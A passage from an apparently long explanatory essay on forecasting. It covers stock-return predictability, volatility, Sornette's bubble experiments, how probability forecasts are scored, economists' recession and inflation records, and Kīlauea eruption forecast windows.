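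Campbell and Thompson show that this raises the investor's average gain by a proportion roughly equal to R² divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio, which here is 0.5% divided by 1.2%, or about 40%. For an investor with moderate aversion to risk, the increase is about 2 percentage points a year. Part of it is compensation for taking more risk, and trading costs would reduce it. Still, we should expect R² to be small, because a monthly forecast with a large R² would be, in their words, "too profitable to believe".

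Later tests have mostly been disappointing. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) examined 29 newer variables with data to the end of 2021. More than a third no longer had any significant relationship with returns, even in hindsight, and half of the rest produced poor forecasts. A small number still performed reasonably well. An earlier draft, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists 54 tests of old and new variables, 38 of which produced worse forecasts than the past average return. One variable explained 3.8% of the variation in returns in hindsight but had an out-of-sample R² of −2.2%.

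### Patterns that fade after publication

Other researchers look for patterns that predict which shares will do better than others. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 such patterns from 80 published studies. For each pattern, they calculated the return from buying the 20% of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the 20% with the lowest.

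This return averaged 0.58% a month in the period the original researchers studied, 0.40% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.26% after publication. McLean and Pontiff also compared each pattern with its own record in the original period, and found that returns were 26% lower between that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

The first decline gives an upper limit for how much of the original returns came from luck and from searching through many variables, since traders who had read early drafts may have caused part of the decline. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the patterns from the research and traded on them. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well, since trading in the relevant shares increased after publication and returns remained higher where the shares were risky or costly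 to trade. Patterns that anyone could find from price and trading data seem to have faded more than others, which is consistent with Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about cheap information.

These patterns are partly self-defeating forecasts. Publication weakened them, but McLean and Pontiff could reject the hypothesis that the returns had disappeared completely.

### What can be forecast: the size of price changes

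Volatility, the typical size of price changes, is much easier to forecast than their direction because it comes in clusters. Large changes tend to follow large changes, and quiet days tend to follow quiet days. Robert Engle introduced a statistical model of this in 1982. A simple rule of the same kind is

σ²ₜ₊₁ = 0.94σ²ₜ + 0.06r²ₜ,

where σₜ is the volatility forecast for day t and rₜ is that day's return.

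Suppose the volatility forecast is 1% and the market then falls by 5%. The new variance is 0.94 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, so the forecast for the next day rises to about 1.56%. If returns are normally distributed, the probability of a move of more than 3% in either direction rises from 0.3% to 5.5%. A 5% rise in the market would have the same effect, because the rule squares the return.

Competition does not remove this pattern, because a trader who knows that tomorrow's price change will be large still doesn't know whether to buy or sell. Traders can use the forecast to price options, which are worth more when prices are volatile, but this doesn't make the share price less volatile. The pattern is also consistent with Samuelson's theorem, since he proved only that price changes are uncorrelated, which is weaker than proving they are independent. According to *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff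 Puzzle* (2025), the hardest benchmark to beat for exchange rates is a random walk with changing volatility, which always predicts no change but varies the range around that prediction.

### Fat tails

A distribution has fat tails if extreme outcomes are more common than in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. If daily returns were normal with a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of more than 5% would happen about once every 14,000 years. The S&P 500 index fell by more than 5% on four days in March 2020.

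Volatility clustering partly explains why large falls are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose the standard deviation of a market's daily returns is 0.8% on 95% of days and 2.8% on the other 5%. The standard deviation over all days is 1%, but the market falls by more than 5% in a day about once every two years. A forecaster who assumed a normal distribution would describe typical days well but badly underestimate how often crashes happen.

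Changing volatility is only part of the explanation. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20%, which would be practically impossible even on one of the imaginary market's turbulent days. Forecasters therefore often use distributions with fatter tails, but these are hard to estimate because the most extreme events are rare. They can improve the estimated probability of a crash without predicting when it will happen.

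### Sornette's bubble model

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues claim that they can estimate when a bubble is most likely to end. In their model, investors imitate each other, so a rising price makes it rise faster still, much as in Soros's account of booms. Before the critical time T, when this growth has to end, the price P follows

ln P = A + B(T − t)ᵐ + C(T − t)ᵐ cos[ω ln(T − t) + φ].

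The formula has seven parameters: A, B, C, T, m, ω and φ. Its first two terms describe accelerating growth. If B is −0.1, m is 0.5 and we measure time in months, the price rises by about 10.5% between 16 and 9 months before T. It rises by the same percentage over the next five months, again over the following three, and again in the last month. Under ordinary exponential growth, each of these rises would take the same amount of time.

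The last term adds oscillations that speed up as T approaches. If ω is about 9, each oscillation takes half as long as the one before, so they might peak 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before T. Analysts fit the formula to past prices to estimate T.

Such a pattern could survive even if traders knew about it. To compensate investors for a 5% chance of a 20% crash next month, the price must rise by about 1% if no crash occurs. For a 20% chance, it must rise by 5%. Accelerating growth could therefore reflect a rising risk of a crash without offering anyone an easy profit. *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008) explains that T is only the most probable time for a crash, which may come earlier or not at all. The group's preliminary estimate is that about a third of bubbles end smoothly.

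The group's earlier evidence was a list of successes. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (2009) counts among them the peaks in British house prices in 2004, American house prices in 2006 and oil in 2008, and two Chinese stock market bubbles. To judge this record, we would also need to know how many of the group's forecasts failed.

### Forecasts in a sealed envelope

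Sornette's group at ETH Zurich designed the Financial Bubble Experiment to answer this objection. Every week they scanned thousands of price series for the pattern and chose the strongest cases. They fitted the formula to many stretches of each series, and to artificial data with similar random errors, to get a range of dates for T. They wrote their forecasts in a document but at first published only its digital fingerprint, a code that would change if anyone altered the text. They released the document about six months later.

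This design prevents researchers from changing forecasts or hiding failures. It also stops the forecasts from influencing the market, because nobody can trade on a forecast's fingerprint alone. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2026) has since adopted the design to test the same formula on a volcano.

In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) made four forecasts in the first round. They gave a 60% probability to each date range in the table.

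| Asset | Forecast end of bubble | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped in this period; an 11% fall came later |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had already slowed before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall began in this period |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall, then a recovery |

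The group counted Brazil and gold as successes, but acknowledged that it would have been better to define success in advance. Without that definition, a pause in growth could count, and a pause is much easier to find than a crash. By May 2010 gold had passed its previous peak. In the second round that month, Sornette and colleagues (2010) again diagnosed a bubble in gold, this time priced in Swiss francs, and gold kept rising until 2011.

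In a larger third round, the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010) diagnosed 27 bubbles and gave dates for 25. The group later scored its own timing on a scale it called "somewhat subjective", and at least 15 of the 25 forecasts got the best mark. However, most of the 27 assets had a major fall within three days of the last prices the group used. Because shares in Mumbai, London and New York fell together with copper, corn and silver, the 15 best marks were closer to one success than to 15 separate ones. Cotton also got the best mark for timing, although by March 2011 it cost far more than before its fall in November.

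Critics have focused on how well the formula determines T. David Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano showed that very different values of T can fit the same prices almost equally well, and argued that the published ranges of dates were probably too narrow. George Chang and James Feigenbaum found that share prices before the 1987 crash contained almost no information about the oscillations. Sornette's later work supports part of this criticism. *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019) cites tests that he and Guilherme Demos published in 2017, which found that the model identifies the start of a bubble much better than its end.

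The sealed forecasts are better evidence than the earlier list, but they do not show that the model beats chance. To find out, researchers would need to define the end of a bubble in advance, compare the model's dates with randomly chosen periods of the same length for the same assets, and continue the test through many separate market falls.

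## Probability forecasts and the record of economists

Sornette's group gave a 60% probability to each of its first four bubble forecasts. If that probability was right, two or three of the four should have come true, so one or two failures would be weak evidence against the method. Forecasters of recessions, growth and inflation often use probabilities too. Giving probabilities is more honest than naming a single outcome, but it makes the forecasts harder to check.

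### What a 30% chance of recession means

An economist who puts the chance of a recession next year at 30% implies that recessions will follow about 30% of her 30% forecasts. Neither a recession nor a year of growth would show that she was wrong, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

A long series of outcomes can refute an economist's probability forecasts. Suppose she forecasts a 30% chance of recession on 20 separate occasions, which implies about six recessions. If her probabilities were right and the occasions were independent, the chance of 12 or more would be only about 0.5%, so 12 recessions would be strong evidence that her probabilities were too low. Smaller errors take longer to detect. If the true probability were 20% each time, it would take roughly 80 forecasts to distinguish the error from chance, more than an economist who makes one forecast a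 year could produce in a career.

A forecaster is calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen, but this is easy to achieve without skill. Anyone who knows an event's base rate, meaning how often it happens overall, can be calibrated by repeating that number every year. Good forecasts also need sharpness, which means the probabilities move away from the base rate and towards 0% or 100%.

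Sharper probabilities are useful even if they never reach 50%. Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on preparations that would save it $5 million in a recession. Preparing is worth the cost if the probability of recession is above 20%. A rise from 12.5% to 30% should therefore change the firm's decision, although a forecaster who could answer only yes or no would say no both times.

### Scoring the forecasts

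Suppose recessions begin in one year of eight. Someone who always says there will be no recession is right 87.5% of the time without knowing anything about the economy, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure of skill. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a better one:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always saying "no", or 0%, gives an error of 1 in one year of eight and a score of 0.125. Always saying 12.5% gives 0.125 × 0.875² + 0.875 × 0.125², or 0.109.

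The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better. The table compares four forecasters over 80 years in which ten recessions begin. Two of the forecasters can identify 20 risky years, in which seven of the recessions begin.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.125 | Infinite |
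| Always 12.5% | 0.109 | 0.377 |
| 35% in risky years, 5% in others | 0.093 | 0.311 |
| 90% in risky years, 1% in others | 0.169 | 0.563 |

The forecaster who says 35% or 5% does best because she is calibrated and fairly sharp. The one who says 90% or 1% knows just as much about which years are risky, but her forecasts are so overconfident that they do worse than repeating the base rate.

The two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a recession follows a forecast of 1%, the Brier score for that year is 0.980 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. With a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier score would rise only to 0.998, but the logarithmic score would rise to 6.9. A forecast of 0% for something that happens gives an infinite logarithmic score, which later successes cannot offset. That makes sense for a bank that an unforeseen crisis could ruin, but it is a harsh way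 to judge a forecaster's whole career.

With both scores, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability she believes, as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. If she believes the probability is 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.21 if she says 30%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 0%. If we averaged the absolute gap between p and o instead of its square, her expected score would be 0.42 if she said 30% but only 0.30 if she said 0%, so she would do better by misreporting her belief.

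### Five recessions out of 153

Most published growth forecasts are single numbers, and a negative one amounts to predicting a recession. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) uses the average forecasts of private economists for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts any year in which a country's output fell as a recession. There were 153 such years, or 12% of the total, close to the one in eight in the example.

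| When economists made the forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms | Average error in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points too high |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points too high |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points too high |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points too high |

Someone who always predicted growth would have been wrong 153 times. The economists' forecasts for the following year did no better by this measure: those made in April were wrong 156 times and those made in October 157 times, counting both missed recessions and false alarms.

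The measure is somewhat unfair to economists. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that output will shrink by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. The average is growth of 1.5%, so her forecast would appear in the table as a miss, even though she thought a recession was more than twice as likely as usual. But a forecaster who saw the danger would at least have lowered her growth forecast. Forecasts made in April of the year before a recession averaged about 3%, nearly the same as those for other years. Economists began to lower them only around the middle of that year.

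Official forecasts were no better. In April of the year before, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast six of the 153 recessions, and its errors were almost the same as those of private economists. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a similar finding by the economist Andrew Brigden, who said that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

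Economists also revised the forecasts too slowly. Samuelson's argument about prices implies that nobody should be able to predict the next revision of a forecast that already reflects everything people know. But An and colleagues found that when economists lowered a growth forecast by one percentage point between October and April, they typically lowered it by another third of a point by the following October. This pattern was too weak to detect in recession years, when economists cut their forecasts faster, though still not fast enough.

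Broer and Kohlhas found in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that individual professionals revise their forecasts too much. The average forecast can still move slowly if different people take account of the news at different times, so a slow average does not mean that each economist is slow to change their mind.

### Do forecasters pay for predicting a recession?

An economist's employer may judge her by her reputation rather than by a Brier score. Suppose an economist at a large bank believes there is a 40% chance of recession. If she alone predicts one, her reputation gains 10 points if she is right and loses 10 if she is wrong. If she predicts growth, her reputation loses only 2 points if a recession comes, because everyone else missed it too, and otherwise stays the same. Her expected change in reputation is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 points if she predicts a recession and 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8 points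 if she predicts growth, so she predicts growth.

An unknown consultant has less to lose. If he loses only 2 points for a false alarm and the other payoffs are the same, predicting a recession has an expected payoff of 2.8 points. He would predict one even if he thought the chance was only 20%. The same motive, to protect or build a reputation, can make some forecasters too cautious and others too bold.

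Mitchell and Pearce studied the interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts that a panel of economists gave the Wall Street Journal. Their results fit the idea that independent forecasters make more radical predictions than those who work for financial institutions.

It is less clear that such incentives explain the missed recessions. An and colleagues suggested the idea but did not test it directly, and their finding that economists also missed booms counts against it. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low. Fear of wrongly predicting a recession cannot explain that, although a general fear of standing out could. An and colleagues thought their evidence favoured a lack of information over a lack of incentives, at least to some extent. This seems right, because an economist more willing to predict recessions would also have raised more false alarms unless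 she could tell which years were dangerous.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks professional forecasters to divide 100% probability among possible ranges for growth and inflation. In May 2024, they gave an average probability of 40% to one measure of inflation ending the year between 2.5% and 2.9%. Economists can use these answers to work out how large each forecaster expects their own errors to be.

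Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares the errors forecasters expected with the errors they made from 1982 to 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times as large as the forecasters' answers implied. If errors are normally distributed, a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time would contain it only about 59% to 76% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the forecasters were, if anything, slightly too cautious.

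These estimates are imprecise. For growth, the overconfidence was statistically clear only at the longest horizons, and for inflation it could have arisen by chance. Some forecasters also expected a typical error in their growth forecast of less than one percentage point, while others expected more than two, so they could not all have been right about the uncertainty.

The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a starker result from research on 16,559 forecasts in the same survey. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident but right 23% of the time. Even when they claimed to be certain, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. An average over all forecasts can hide differences between short and long horizons, but forecasters who are wrong about a third of the time when they claim certainty are poorly calibrated at any horizon.

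Reputation does not obviously explain this, because the survey does not reveal who gave which answer. Forecasters may instead trust their own judgement too much. *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, 2022) compared survey forecasts with those of a machine-learning program that used publicly available data. It found that even professionals gave too much weight to judgement and too little to public information, and that their forecasts swung between optimism and pessimism. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by separating out how forecasters responded to public information. If these findings are right, forecasters could improve by relying more on a statistical model, though this would not help with shocks that no data signal in advance.

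### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Central banks employ many of the best-equipped forecasters, and almost all of them failed to predict the rise in inflation after the pandemic. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, who had led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks. The table shows typical (root mean squared) errors in inflation forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points.

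| Central bank | 2015 to 2019 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

If the Bank of England had judged its uncertainty by its errors from 2015 to 2019, it would have expected inflation to be within about one percentage point of its forecast 90% of the time. The later errors were more than four times that. Past errors are a good guide to future ones only while shocks to the economy stay about the same size.

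Bernanke thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable. British gas prices rose by 520% between the start of 2021 and August 2022, partly because Russia invaded Ukraine, which financial markets and outside experts had not foreseen either. The same shocks hit all six banks, so their failures are not independent evidence against their methods.

Some of the error may have come from the models. The Bank of England's main model assumed that people's long-run inflation expectations would stay at 2%, so it tended to predict that inflation would return to target quickly. Staff also built each forecast by adjusting the previous one, and Bernanke thought this could hide a change in how the economy worked. He suggested rerunning old forecasts with the energy prices and interest rates that actually followed, to see how much error remained that unexpected changes in those prices and rates could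 not explain.

The Bank's published forecasts are also conditional. In August 2022 it forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would not help households with their energy bills. Most people expected the government to help, but the Bank had to use announced policy, so it published a forecast that its own policymakers probably did not believe.

### The recession that did not come in 2023

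By late 2022, many economists were predicting an American recession. In October the average probability in the Wall Street Journal's survey was 63%, and a model at Bloomberg Economics estimated a 100% chance of a recession within a year. The yield curve, which Cochrane had called a good warning sign, also signaled a recession. But output and employment kept growing.

The outcome refuted the 100% forecast but not the 63% forecast, because even when 63% is the correct probability, there will be no recession more than a third of the time. For that year, a forecast of 63% had a Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.02 for a forecast of 12.5%, but a single year is little evidence of which method is better.

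Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in July 2022, explained why so many people were confident of a recession. Most recessions result from mistakes by policymakers, who then try not to repeat them, so a pattern that preceded the last recession may not precede the next. Sumner described this as an arms race between forecasters and the Federal Reserve. He thought 2022 was different because the Fed had to slow spending to control inflation and might accept a recession to do so. This was a good reason to raise the probability of a recession above its base rate, but not to be certain of one, since inflation could also fall for other reasons, such as cheaper energy.

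The episode also shows that economists are sometimes willing to predict recessions. They may find it easier when many others are doing the same, as the reputation example implies.

### Risk, uncertainty and probabilities without a sound basis

Some economists doubt that probabilities like 63% mean much, and they can appeal to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight explained that people can measure a risk by calculation, as with dice, or by counting many similar cases, as an insurer does with house fires. He called a situation uncertain when it was too unusual to group with others. Keynes agreed that such situations exist, and in 1937 he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the rate of interest twenty years ahead.

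We can count recessions, but how often they occur depends on which cases we include. An American recession has begun in about 15% of years since the Second World War and in about 20% since 1857, while output fell in 12% of the cases that An and colleagues studied. Nobody can show that any one of these groups is the right basis for a 2027 forecast.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti offered a way around the problem in the 1920s and 1930s by treating probabilities as degrees of belief. If the most you would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a recession is 30 cents, your probability of recession is 30%. By this definition an economist can always state a probability. But that probability measures only what the economist believes, and the economist may have no good reason to believe it.

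A record of calibration partly answers this objection. If events to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance have happened about 30% of the time over hundreds of questions, her probabilities are useful even if she cannot explain how she reached them. However, the record supports only forecasts similar to those in it. Years of accurate probabilities for ordinary growth and inflation would not show that she could assign sound probabilities to the effects of the first great pandemic in a century.

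### From fan charts to scenarios

The Bank of England introduced fan charts in the 1990s to show measurable uncertainty, and other central banks copied them. A line shows past inflation, then spreads into coloured bands that widen with time. The central band is supposed to contain actual inflation about 30% of the time, and the whole fan about 90%.

Staff based the fan's width on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those from 2020. The policymakers could then widen or narrow the fan, or make it lopsided. If they gave a 50% chance to inflation of 2%, a 15% chance to 1% and a 35% chance to 4%, the most likely outcome would be 2%, but the average would be 2.55%. The Bank published both the most likely outcome and the average.

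Bernanke recommended abolishing the charts. He found that policymakers' adjustments had little or no basis in data, so the charts suggested more precision than the Bank had. The charts for different variables were also inconsistent with each other. Policymakers who become less certain about inflation should usually become less certain about growth and unemployment too, but the Bank did not systematically adjust the charts together. The public also paid the charts little attention. Reis (2017) likewise complained that the media report forecasts as single numbers even when economists supply ranges.

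In place of the charts, Bernanke proposed publishing the Bank's past errors, describing the risks in words, and adding scenarios for what would happen if, say, energy prices rose sharply. Scenarios suit Knight's uncertainty because the Bank can describe a danger without inventing a probability for it. But they are harder to check than the charts, which we can test by counting how often inflation leaves the 90% band over many years. A scenario has no probability to compare with a frequency, and if its assumptions turn out to be false, the outcome can't show it was wrong.

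The Bank adopted a scenario-based approach in 2025. In April 2026, because of the war in Iran, it went further by publishing three scenarios instead of a single forecast (Reuters, 2026). Taylor writes in *Central reservations* that the only recent precedent was in May 2020, when the Bank replaced its central forecast and fan chart with one illustrative scenario.

In the mildest of the Bank's three April scenarios, oil and gas prices followed the path that futures markets implied, households cut their spending, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. By November the Bank expected a peak of 4.9%, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*. The April scenario was not necessarily mistaken, because the Bank had never said its assumptions would hold, but the change shows why a reader might want to know how likely each scenario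 was.

Former members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee still favour using scenarios, according to Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions to Bernanke's review and describe a wider debate that includes whether the committee should publish its own expected path for interest rates. The Bank has also begun to examine its record more openly. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) assesses its past forecasts statistically, and the Bank released the code so that outsiders can repeat the analysis.

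### Outlooks for the year ahead

Banks and advisory firms are usually less open about their records. In an opinion article for Fortune, *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from 15 institutions. A second researcher scored each one independently. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets, and only three predictions explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. Banks also set poor targets for American shares. They expected gains in 2022, when shares fell by 19%, and were too pessimistic about 2023, when shares rose by 24%.

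The 16% is hard to interpret without a benchmark. An outlook that lists ten risks is more likely to name the right one than one that lists three, and someone has to decide afterwards which event moved the market. Mouynes also runs an advisory firm, so she has an interest in showing that existing outlooks are poor. Her better point is that most outlooks give no probabilities or deadlines, so nobody can score a statement like "trade is a risk", which is compatible with any outcome.

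She also warns against judging forecasters by their successes alone. One lecturer became famous for predicting the war between the United States and Iran, but he had made hundreds of predictions, most of them wrong or still unresolved. Her own example of a good forecast needs more support by the same standard. A statistical model's four likeliest semi-finalists for the 2026 football World Cup were correct, but one tournament is not enough to show that its probabilities were calibrated.

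In the latest survey of American macroeconomists, the most common answer for when the next recession will start was 2029 or later. An economist who knew only the base rate should give the same answer. If a recession has a one in eight chance of starting in any year, the chance that none starts in 2027 or 2028 is (7/8)², or about 77%.

The survey's question about causes is more informative. The economists thought the most likely trigger was a collapse in spending on artificial intelligence. Econbrowser points out that this may be hard to separate from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500. Knowing the likely trigger helps people decide what to watch, even if nobody can say when it will happen.

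### What economists should have to forecast

Reis (2017), in *Is Something Really Wrong with Macroeconomics?*, accepts that macroeconomic forecasts are poor but denies that this discredits the subject. He treats forecasting as one of four uses of macroeconomics, alongside research, policy advice and teaching. Economists failed to predict the recession of 2008, but in his view knowledge of earlier crises helped central banks prevent it from becoming a second Great Depression. Few other fields of economics have to make unconditional forecasts.

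Reis also argues that the fair equivalent of a doctor predicting how an infection will develop over the next day is an economist predicting a coffee shop's sales next week after it doubles its prices. He expects that an economist with enough data and some experiments could do this well. Macroeconomists have to predict a country's output one to five years ahead, with much less money than medical researchers have. In 2015 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had a budget of $4.2 billion, while the National Science Foundation's Division of Social and Economic Sciences had $98 million.

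These points defend economists better than they defend their forecasts. Overconfident ranges are a failure even when the task is hard, because a forecaster who knows little can still give a range wide enough to show it. Reis also guesses that doctors would do almost as badly if they had to forecast the yearly change in deaths among patients who go to hospital with a stroke. He offers no data, and there is reason to doubt it. One person's stroke rarely causes another's, so in a large country most of the chance variation cancels out, whereas in a recession one firm's cuts reduce other firms' sales.

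## Volcanoes: forecasting a system that does not react to the forecast

An economic forecast may fail partly because people react to it. An eruption forecast cannot fail for that reason, because forecasts do not affect how magma (molten rock underground) moves. Eruptions are still hard to predict, and volcanologists usually give a range of dates or a probability rather than a yes or no.

Kīlauea, on the island of Hawaii, has an unusually long record of such forecasts. Since 23 December 2024, lava has fountained from a crater at its summit in episodes that generally last less than 12 hours, usually separated by pauses of days or weeks. The Hawaiian Volcano Observatory, part of the US Geological Survey (USGS), has issued forecast windows since the fifth episode, in January 2025. According to USGS's *Volcano Updates* (2026), the 57th episode took place on 23 November 2026, and the next was likely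 to begin between 4 and 14 December.

### How refilling magma tilts the ground

Johanson (2026), a geophysicist at the observatory, compares the magma chamber beneath the crater to a balloon. During an episode the chamber loses magma and shrinks, so the ground around it tilts inwards. During the pause, magma from deeper down refills the chamber, and the ground bulges and tilts outwards. Tiltmeters record these changes in microradians. One microradian is a slope of one millimetre per kilometre.

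Since episode 5, fountains have usually started once the ground had regained about as much tilt as it lost in the previous episode. The forecast is therefore a short calculation:

days to wait = (tilt lost − tilt regained) / tilt regained per day.

Suppose the ground lost 20 microradians of tilt, has regained 14 and is regaining one a day. The next episode should start in six days. But if refilling slows and the ground regains only 0.6 microradians a day, it will take ten days, and if the episode starts once the ground has regained 18 microradians, it will take four. Nobody can know which will happen, so a forecast has to give a range of several days.

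The observatory learned early on that the amount of tilt Kīlauea regains before an eruption could change. The volcano regained about 6 microradians before both the second and third episodes. It passed that level again on 8 January 2025 but still had not erupted two days later. USGS (2025) suggested that it might now need about 12, because the third episode had lasted more than eight days and drained much more magma. The same article says that windows of high probability "aren't true forecasts", which require an accurate estimate of when something will happen. The observatory gives a more precise forecast when it raises its alert level to orange, but for an eruption near the summit this may be only minutes or hours ahead.

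The measurements can also mislead. Heavy storms in March 2026 left so much groundwater around the tiltmeters that the ground shifted, and they recorded this as tilt. A second method helps to catch such errors. Before episode 49, the observatory also used a model based on the speed of seismic waves, which does not depend on the tilt target. USGS (2026) reported that on 13 June both methods forecast the episode for the next few days, and it began within that window.

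### One window and its revisions

Episode 55, on 17 October 2026, lowered the tilt by 21 microradians. The observatory then issued five successive forecast windows for episode 56. Big Island Video News' *Another Eruptive Episode At Kīlauea Summit Forecast By Scientists* (2026) reported the first of these.

| Date of forecast | Microradians regained, out of 21 | Window for episode 56 |
|---|---|---|
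| 20 October | 8.6 | 27 October to 6 November |
| 26 October | 13.2 | 31 October to 6 November |
| 27 October | 13.4 | 1 to 7 November |
| 2 November, morning | 17.8 | 4 to 7 November |
| 2 November, afternoon | | 2 to 7 November |

By 20 October the ground had been regaining nearly 3 microradians of tilt a day. At that rate it would have reached 21 microradians by about 24 October, but refilling normally slows during a pause, so the first forecast window started after that date. On 26 October the tilt stopped increasing and fell slightly, and USGS delayed the start of the window by four days.

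The forecast date depended heavily on the refilling rate. According to the USGS notice of 2 November, the ground had regained 4.4 microradians in six days, but only 0.4 in the last 24 hours. At the six-day rate it would reach the target on about 6 November, and at the 24-hour rate on 10 November. About two and a half hours after the notice, lava began to pour from the north vent. Such overflows often precede fountains, so the observatory extended the forecast window to begin that afternoon, according to Maui Now's *Precursory eruptive activity begins ahead of episode 56* (2026).

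The fountains started at 12:10 p.m. on 5 November, within all five windows. The revisions had kept the forecast correct and made it more useful, for example to people downwind who need to prepare for falling tephra, the fragments of cooled lava that the fountains throw out.

A narrower window is not always better, even when it uses newer data. The first window for episode 52 was 24 July to 3 August. By 27 July the observatory had narrowed it to 29 July to 2 August. On 28 July it moved the window forward again, and the fountains started that evening. A tourist who had booked flights for the narrower window would have arrived too late.

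### Six hits out of ten

The table compares an early forecast window for each of ten episodes in 2026 with the date the fountains started. It draws on the observatory's notices and news reports of them, and leaves out episodes 49, 50 and 54.

| Episode | Early window | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 19 to 26 April | 23 April | Hit |
| 46 | First week of May | 5 May | Hit |
| 47 | 12 to 17 May | 14 or 15 May | Hit |
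| 48 | 22 to 27 May | 1 June | Miss |
| 51 | 6 to 10 July | 15 July | Miss |
| 52 | 24 July to 3 August | 28 July | Hit |
| 53 | 6 to 14 August | 12 August | Hit |
| 55 | 7 to 12 September | 17 October | Miss |
| 56 | 27 October to 6 November | 5 November | Hit |
| 57 | 16 to 21 November | 23 November | Miss |

The travel website Beat of Hawaii did its own count in *Can You Actually Time A Hawaii Vacation To See Kilauea Erupt?* and found that nine of the ten broad ranges for episodes 45 to 54 contained the start of the episode. The table includes two misses from the same period, so the score depends partly on which of several windows one counts. For episode 57, the early window missed by just over a day. The revised window of 20 to 23 November, reported in Maui Now's *Window for next Kīlauea lava fountaining episode pushed back* (2026), was right, but the fountains did not start until 15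 minutes into its last day.

Revising the forecast did not always help. For episode 48, the observatory narrowed its early window to 25–26 May, then moved it to 28–30 May and later to 29–31 May. The fountains started at 4:40 a.m. on 1 June, less than five hours after the last window closed.

All four misses in the table were windows set too early. This fits Johanson's explanation that the observatory most often has to revise a window because refilling has slowed or reversed. The windows that missed were also narrower, averaging about six days compared with nearly nine for the hits. We can't tell whether the windows were calibrated, because the notices call an episode "likely" without giving a probability.

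A simple rule is a useful benchmark here, as it was for exchange rates. The rule needs no instruments and assumes that the next gap between episodes will equal the last one, give or take three days. For episodes 47, 48, 53, 55, 56 and 57, it would have been right three times out of six, as often as the early windows in the table. Six episodes are far too few to rank the methods, but some of the early windows' success probably came from the regular timing of the eruptions rather than from the tilt data.

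Tilt data seem more useful shortly before an episode. On 24 August the ground was regaining about 3 microradians of tilt a day, and the observatory expected episode 54 on one of the next two days. The episode began the following morning.

### The pattern breaks

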